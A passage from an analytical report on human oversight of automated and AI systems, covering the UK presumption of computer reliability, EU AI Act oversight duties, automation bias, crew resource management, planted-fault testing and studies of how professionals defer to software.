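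A judge who dismisses the possibility of a computer error without examining it may be treating the machine as an authority, while a judge who applies the legal presumption that the computer was working correctly, because the court has no contrary evidence, is obeying the law. Both reach the same verdict, but only the second would necessarily change approach if Parliament changed the rule.

### Attempts at reform

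In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice published *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, a call for evidence that sought views on the presumption. The ministry warned that new rules of evidence would not prevent deliberate failures to disclose faults, Legal Cheek reports. This is a serious limit in light of Horizon. Even if prosecutors had been obliged to show that the system worked, the Post Office, which concealed the system's bugs, might have said that it did. But the obligation would at least have required someone to vouch for the system and let the defence question that person.

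In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have restored section 69. She withdrew it on 11 February after asking the government to return with its own proposal, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The bill became law on 8 May, according to UK Parliament, so any change to the presumption in the Act would have had to come from a later amendment. In September 2026 the government's page still described the call for evidence as closed, which suggests the ministry had not yet published its conclusions. The rest of the inquiry's report was also unpublished when its chairman gave an update in July 2026.

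Successive ministers had resisted reform because almost every criminal case now involves some computer evidence, and having to prove that each system is reliable could delay the courts. Baroness Kidron replied in the Lords that if computer evidence is so common, it is even more important that the law not exempt it from scrutiny. The risk of delay is a reasonable concern for a text message or routine timestamp that nobody disputes, but a much weaker one when the case against a defendant depends on software that she says is wrong.

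Restoring section 69 might not suit newer systems. Probable Futures, an academic project, told the ministry that both section 69 and the presumption are out of date, because police and courts now use AI systems whose outputs are probabilities. Such a system can work exactly as intended and still be wrong about a particular person. Another peer gave the example of shops where facial recognition systems matched innocent customers to a watch list and staff treated the match as infallible. Those customers needed someone to look at their faces and ask how often such a match is wrong, and proof that the software was running properly would not have helped them.

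## What follows for human oversight

A shop assistant who receives a facial recognition match can compare the customer's face with the photograph on the watch list. Whether she does so, and whether she lets the customer go if the faces differ, depends on her training, the time she has and what her manager would do if she wrongly overruled the system. A course on false matches may help her notice and judge one, but she may still call security if she is afraid to overrule the system. Employers therefore need to know whether a measure helps staff notice errors, judge them or act on them.

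The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, reviewed many such measures in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The evidence for them is uneven.

### Helping overseers notice and judge faults

The EDPS recommends showing overseers sample cases in which the system failed and teaching them how to respond. It cites a study of industrial process control as evidence that experiencing failures in training reduces automation bias. General instruction about a system's limits, by contrast, did not eliminate automation bias among the physicians in Pakistan.

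People may rely too much on a system even when they know they are doing so. Shortly before the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot in 2016, the company's president, Jon McNeill, tested the driving aid. Kahn and colleagues quote his email, in which he admitted driving past exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls, and said he knew this was "not a recommended use".

Warnings have a mixed record too. The driver who died in 2016 had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023, after US regulators had linked foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes, Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made the alerts more prominent and could suspend the steering aid for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Owners received no training with the update and could ignore the instructions. Regulators opened a new investigation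 four months later, though that doesn't show the update failed. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users, which would at least require people to show they understand a system before they rely on it.

Training on known errors covers only the faults that somebody has already found. A course made up mostly of failures could also teach people to reject sound advice, so employers should test afterwards whether people accept bad advice and whether they reject sound advice.

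Planting faults during normal work tests whether people notice them. In airport security, Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable times, and screeners learn immediately whether they caught them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) argues that this keeps screeners vigilant but gives no detection rates.

Planted faults also let an employer measure an overseer's performance when real faults are rare. Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 cases a week and the system gets one of them wrong. She will see only about 100 real faults in two years, and nobody may know how many she missed. If her employer plants ten faults a week, it can test her on 100 known faults in ten weeks. If she catches 80 of them, the margin of error on her detection rate is about eight percentage points.

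Employers must be able to withdraw a planted fault before it does harm, which is easy with an X-ray image but harder with a benefit payment. The screener's test covers only noticing and judging, because a screener who reports a suspicious suitcase contradicts nobody. To test the later steps, an employer would have to plant a fault that a senior colleague appears to have accepted. That would deceive staff much as Hofling deceived his nurses, so it should be done in a simulator, with people who have agreed to such tests.

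Another measure is to have overseers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. The EDPS suggests this for non-urgent tasks. It forces people to look at the evidence, which prevents the weak form of automation bias, but they can still abandon a correct judgement after seeing the machine's, as some dermatology physicians did in the study by Chanda and colleagues.

Recording people's first judgements also shows how often they defer to a system. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. If the officers would have reached the same conclusion by themselves in all of those cases, they may never have given way to the system. If they would have agreed with it in only 70% of cases, they gave way in 25 of every 30 cases where they disagreed. A record of their first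 judgements could show which of these happened.

Employers can also have a second person review each decision. The EDPS describes two forms of this "four-eyes principle". In sequential review, the second person sees the first person's decision, and in parallel review, neither sees the other's. Suppose each reviewer misses a share *m* of the system's errors when judging independently, and the second simply endorses the first reviewer's decision in a share *d* of cases. Then

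P(both miss an error) = *m* × [*d* + (1 − *d*) × *m*].

If each reviewer alone misses 20% of errors (*m*) and the second never defers to the first, 4% of errors get past both. If the second reviewer defers half the time, 12% get past both. If a junior defers to a senior 90% of the time, about 18% do, which is close to the 20% that one reviewer would miss alone. Parallel review reduces the rate of deference (*d*) to zero, but 4% is still optimistic because both reviewers may find the same cases hard or follow the same wrong output.

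### Crew resource management at home and abroad

Crew resource management (CRM) trains crews to share information, check each other's actions and question decisions. Airlines introduced it in the early 1980s, after NASA found that pilot error had played a part in most air crashes. CRM addresses the last two steps of oversight by encouraging juniors to speak up and captains to listen.

Helmreich and colleagues consider CRM successful in American and other Western cockpits, although some pilots never accepted it. They report that training can change attitudes, for example by making pilots more aware that fatigue affects them. It is much harder to show that CRM prevents crashes, because accidents are so rare that an airline can learn little by comparing its record before and after a course.

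Helmreich and colleagues report that trainers then applied CRM "mindlessly" to pilots outside the West and to flight attendants, maintenance staff, dispatchers, nuclear plants and refineries, and that it became less effective. They give no figures for the decline, and national culture may not have been the main cause. A refinery crew's tasks differ from an airline crew's in every country. The researchers also think that many trainees had lost sight of CRM's purpose, which could have weakened it anywhere.

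Helmreich and colleagues responded by studying national cultures and rebuilding the training around catching errors, a goal that pilots in every country share. They argue that asking juniors to assert themselves may work in the United States but would seem "bizarre and unworkable" in many countries with high power distance. Trainers there could instead present a warning as a way to protect the group and save the captain from losing face through a serious mistake. This would lower *k*, the personal downside of speaking up in the earlier inequality. But captains would have to see warnings in the same way, and the researchers acknowledge that the approach still needs testing.

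The problem in medicine was different because the lines of authority between surgeons and anaesthetists in an operating theatre are unclear. Helmreich and colleagues found that most difficulties arose between the teams, yet most courses trained only the anaesthetists, often with an actor playing the surgeon. A group in Basel built a simulator for the whole theatre team. Participants valued the training, but nobody had systematic data on its effects when Helmreich and colleagues were writing.

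By 1993, two years before the Royal Majesty ran aground, the NTSB was already urging shipping companies to adopt bridge resource management, the maritime equivalent of cockpit crew training. Helmreich and colleagues complain that most maritime and medical courses were only lightly adapted from cockpit training and did not account for how those workplaces operate.

### Scripts, stop buttons and protection from blame

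A script for escalating objections tells a junior crew member what to do when a first warning fails. He might first name the problem, then tell the captain how to correct it, and finally take control. The flight engineer on Korean Air Cargo flight 8509 repeated "bank" but never told the captain how to correct it. A script could also give the captain less reason to take offence, because the junior is following a rule. If so, scripts might work especially well where pilots strongly believe in written procedures, as they do in Taiwan and Korea, but this is a conjecture.

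Helmreich and colleagues describe a similar trend in crew resource management, in which airlines wrote required communications into the procedures for flying manoeuvres. This tells crews what to do and lets instructors assess whether they do it. But crews may forget why the communications are required, and each added procedure makes them more likely to skip some procedures. When observers accompanied crews on about 320 flights at three airlines in 1997 and 1998, 54% of the errors they recorded were deliberate departures from procedure. Only 2% of these had consequences, so pilots seem to have chosen fairly safe rules to break. Crews might also be tempted to skip a script for contradicting the captain, and skipping it would be more dangerous.

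If overseers have the right to stop a system, they do not need anyone else to listen to them, but this does not help an overseer who is too afraid to use that right.

Staff may also have a formal right to override an algorithm but be unable to use it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override the result, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. These managers were deferring to authority too, so assertiveness training for the advisers would not have removed the obstacle.

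In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, officials were supposed to check automated debt notices sent to people on welfare. Many sent the notices without proper review. Internal targets rewarded volume over accuracy, so staff had little reason to look for faults.

Protection for people who stop a system has to cover honest mistakes. Suppose a system is wrong once in 1,000 outputs, and an overseer stops 90% of the wrong outputs and 1% of the right ones. She will stop about eleven right outputs for every wrong one. An employer that protects her only when she is right will protect her about one time in twelve, and she will soon learn to let doubtful outputs through. Helmreich and colleagues would not punish people for errors made while trying to follow the rules, but they would not extend this leniency to deliberate violations.

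The best evidence for such protection concerns reports made after the event. In the United States, the Aviation Safety Action Programs shield crew members from regulatory penalties for many kinds of incident they report. A team from management, the pilots' union and the regulator reviews each report and tells the crew member what will happen. American Airlines, the longest-running participant, was receiving more than 3,500 reports a year in the late 1990s. This shows that people will report problems when they feel safe, but not how many accidents the reports prevented or whether crews also spoke up more readily in flight.

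### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act sets out human oversight requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and policing. Providers, the companies that develop or sell a system, must design it so that overseers can understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on the system, which the article calls automation bias.

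The duty to enable overseers to be aware of their tendency to over-rely on a system is a weak safeguard. McNeill was aware of his and still missed his exits. Providers are also badly placed to reduce over-reliance, because they do not set overseers' workload or decide what happens to someone who overrules the system.

Article 14 also bars anyone from acting on a remote biometric identification, such as a face recognised at a distance, until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The article doesn't explicitly require that the second person be unaware of the first person's verdict, though the word "separately" suggests parallel review. National or EU law may waive the rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can have especially serious consequences.

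The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If a deployer has reason to think that using a system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. The 2026 amendment to the Act left the wording on overseers unchanged, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

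Neither article mentions age, nationality, culture or rank. "Authority" in Article 26 comes closest to rank, but it most naturally means the formal power to intervene. An overseer may have that power and still feel unable to contradict a director. Neither article protects overseers from reprisals, although "necessary support" could include such protection. Employers are free to consider differences among overseers, but the articles don't specify how.

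Employers may also find it easy to comply on paper. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that compliance teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of adequate oversight. A chart shows who has formal authority, but not whether anyone has ever used that authority to overrule a machine.

The 2026 amendment postponed both articles, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives these dates:

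| High-risk AI system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, including employment, credit, education and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before those dates | Only after a significant change to their design |
| Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

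The amendment also weakened the duty on staff training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently "AI literate", and now they must take measures to support the development of that literacy. For AI in products, the Commission may limit Article 14 where other EU safety laws give equal or better protection. Much of the evidence on deference comes from civil aviation, where the oversight requirements apply indirectly, through the Commission's duty to take them into account when it writes aviation rules. The Commission is also due to publish guidelines on applying both articles.

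The EDPS's paper fills some of the gaps, although it is not legally binding and does not claim to interpret the law. It lists several false assumptions about oversight, including the belief that overseers have the authority to decide. Overseers may hesitate to overrule a system because they fear the consequences if it proves right, or because they feel unqualified to question it. The paper recommends regular outside audits of how far overseers depend on the system, how much time they have and whether the organisation encourages challenge. After an accident, investigators should ask why the system and procedures allowed the error, as well as why the overseer missed it.

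### Professionals who followed fair and unfair advice alike

Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight corrects discrimination (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). They ran experiments with 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals in Italy and Germany, along with interviews and workshops. Some participants received no AI recommendations, while others received recommendations from one of two systems, only one of which was designed to reduce bias. The EDPS reports that the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones.

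An overseer who cannot tell fair from unfair advice may dilute a system's bias without correcting it. Suppose a system recommends hiring men 20 percentage points more often than equally qualified women, and recruiters left to themselves favour men by 10 points. If recruiters follow the system in 60% of cases, whatever it recommends, and their own judgement in the rest, the final gap is

0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 points.

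With an unbiased system, the gap falls to 4 points. In this invented example, replacing the system narrows the gap by 12 points, while adding recruiters to the biased system narrows it by only 4. If the recruiters had been more biased than the system, their oversight would have widened the gap.

The EDPS reports that participants tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness, and concludes that an organisation's culture can undermine oversight. This may be true, but participants may also have followed both systems alike because they did not notice the bias, which would not be deference. Bias is a pattern across many decisions, and someone who sees one application at a time may be unable to detect it. Employers should audit decisions in bulk if overseers are missing the bias, and change what they reward if overseers are putting the employer's interests first. The results also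 provide little evidence about national culture, because Italy and Germany differ in many other ways.

### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

Results like these support Ben Green's argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that people cannot reliably do what such policies expect of them. Requiring human oversight can therefore make a flawed algorithm seem safe enough to use, leading governments to adopt systems they should have rejected. The overseer may then take the blame for errors she had little chance of catching.

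The EDPS largely agrees. It warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly if they expect people to catch its mistakes. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe cancer treatments. IBM reportedly relied on doctors to notice such errors, but many lacked the time or knowledge to challenge the system. The EDPS's source is a blog post, so the example is weak evidence that the presence of doctors made IBM less careful.

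One reply is that the AI Act does not treat oversight as a substitute for a sound system. Under Article 14, oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after the system has met the Act's other requirements. The wording of the law therefore answers the objection, but in practice regulators might still accept a poor system because its owner can point to a well-qualified overseer.

Another reply is that no review before deployment can foresee every fault. A reviewer could have approved the Royal Majesty's autopilot after testing it thoroughly with a working GPS antenna, and the ship would still have needed someone to keep a lookout. Overseers who miss some errors also still catch others. The dermatology physicians who started with the right answer usually kept it when the language model was wrong, and removing them would have let all of those errors through.

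These replies are compatible with Green's main point, since an overseer can be worth having without being a good reason to approve the system. The EDPS therefore proposes public evaluation and approval before deployment, and outright bans on systems that violate fundamental rights. The legal scholar Johann Laux, whose work the EDPS discusses, would add safeguards against overseers' errors and self-interest. He proposes that organisations justify each system in a detailed report, rotate overseers, share decisions among several people and publish tests of how well the oversight works. Publishing these tests would address Green's objection most directly, because an organisation could no longer claim that its overseers make the system safe if they caught few planted faults.

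### Adapting oversight to group differences

The failure of crew resource management (CRM) training when exported to other countries is a strong argument against giving everyone the same course. A course designed for American crews is not culturally neutral. Being told to contradict the captain may seem natural to first officers in one country and absurd to those in another, and training that ignores this difference will be ineffective.

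But adapting a course to a place is different from giving groups within one workforce different courses. An airline in Taiwan can teach all its pilots, whatever their nationality, to see escalation as a way to protect the captain's standing. An airline in Hong Kong that gave its Asian pilots one course and its Western pilots another would treat each pilot as typical of a group, and pilots who grew up between cultures would fit neither course. It might also teach different phrases to pilots who have to understand each other in the same cockpit.

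The group differences described in earlier sections are also too small to identify who needs help, and even a rather imperfect individual test can do better. Suppose 30 of 100 staff from one country and 40 of 100 from another check their system too rarely. The widest national difference in checking in the drone experiment would suggest a slightly larger gap. If the employer trains only the second group, it uses 100 places to reach 40 of the 70 people who need training. A test that correctly classifies 80% of those who need training and 80% of those who don't would send 82 people for training, including 56 of the 70 who need it.

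Sorting overseers by group also harms those it misclassifies. A Turkish overseer who checks carefully may resent being sent on a course because of her nationality, and her colleagues may start to doubt her judgement. If they then take her warnings less seriously, the measure will have weakened oversight.

The law is another obstacle, especially to selection. EU law forbids employers to discriminate because of ethnic origin or age, although it permits some differences in treatment by age if they are a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. An employer that barred people over 60 from oversight posts would have to justify the rule with evidence. The laboratory studies of older volunteers would probably not be enough, because none tested working overseers. Optional training would be easier to defend than exclusion, but it would not automatically be lawful.

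Some group differences may shrink if the employer improves the system for everyone. In the drone experiment, students from different countries no longer differed significantly in how often they accepted the planner's advice when they were shown the danger behind it. A running list of a system's past errors might help people of any age who have a weak working memory.

However, showing a reason does not always help. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. They chose less accurately when the AI system's recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation. An explanation may give people nothing independent to check, unlike the drone planner's highlight, which let students check the danger on the map.

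### Measuring individuals and teams

The EDPS recommends tailoring training to overseers' expertise, experience and prior knowledge. Employers can assess all of these directly instead of inferring them from nationality or age. They can also plant faults to measure how often each person catches errors, and record first judgements to see how often each person abandons a correct one. Both measures would be more informative than a questionnaire about trust, which has proved a poor predictor of behaviour.

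An authority gradient exists between two people, so an individual score cannot fully capture it. A first officer may speak freely to one captain and stay silent with another. Employers have to observe teams to measure challenging and heeding, as Helmreich and colleagues did on those flights at three airlines. The last row of the table is the product of the published figures in the two rows above it.

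| | Airline A | Airline B | Airline C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside threats per flight, such as bad weather | 3.3 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Crew errors per flight | 0.86 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Share of errors with consequences | 18% | 25% | 7% |
| Errors with consequences per flight | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.18 |

Airline C's crews made almost three times as many errors as Airline A's, but about the same number led to a further error or put the aircraft in a riskier state. Airline B's crews made fewer errors than Airline C's, but far more with these consequences. An employer that counted only errors would have picked the wrong airline for extra training. The table does not prove that Airline C's crews were better at catching mistakes, because they may have made more harmless mistakes, and they faced fewer outside threats. The observers also recorded how crews responded to each error, which is the information needed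 to tell these explanations apart.

Observers using the same method found a fleet whose crews often left checklists unfinished or did not use them at all. Neither the airline's own checks nor government inspections had suggested a problem, probably because pilots follow the rules when an inspector can penalise them. The observers had promised that no information identifying a crew would reach managers or regulators. That promise made the data more accurate, but it also prevented the airline from using them to choose or dismiss individual pilots. An employer that wants to learn how crews normally work and also to assess individuals will need separate measurements, such as anonymous observation for teams and simulator tests for individuals.
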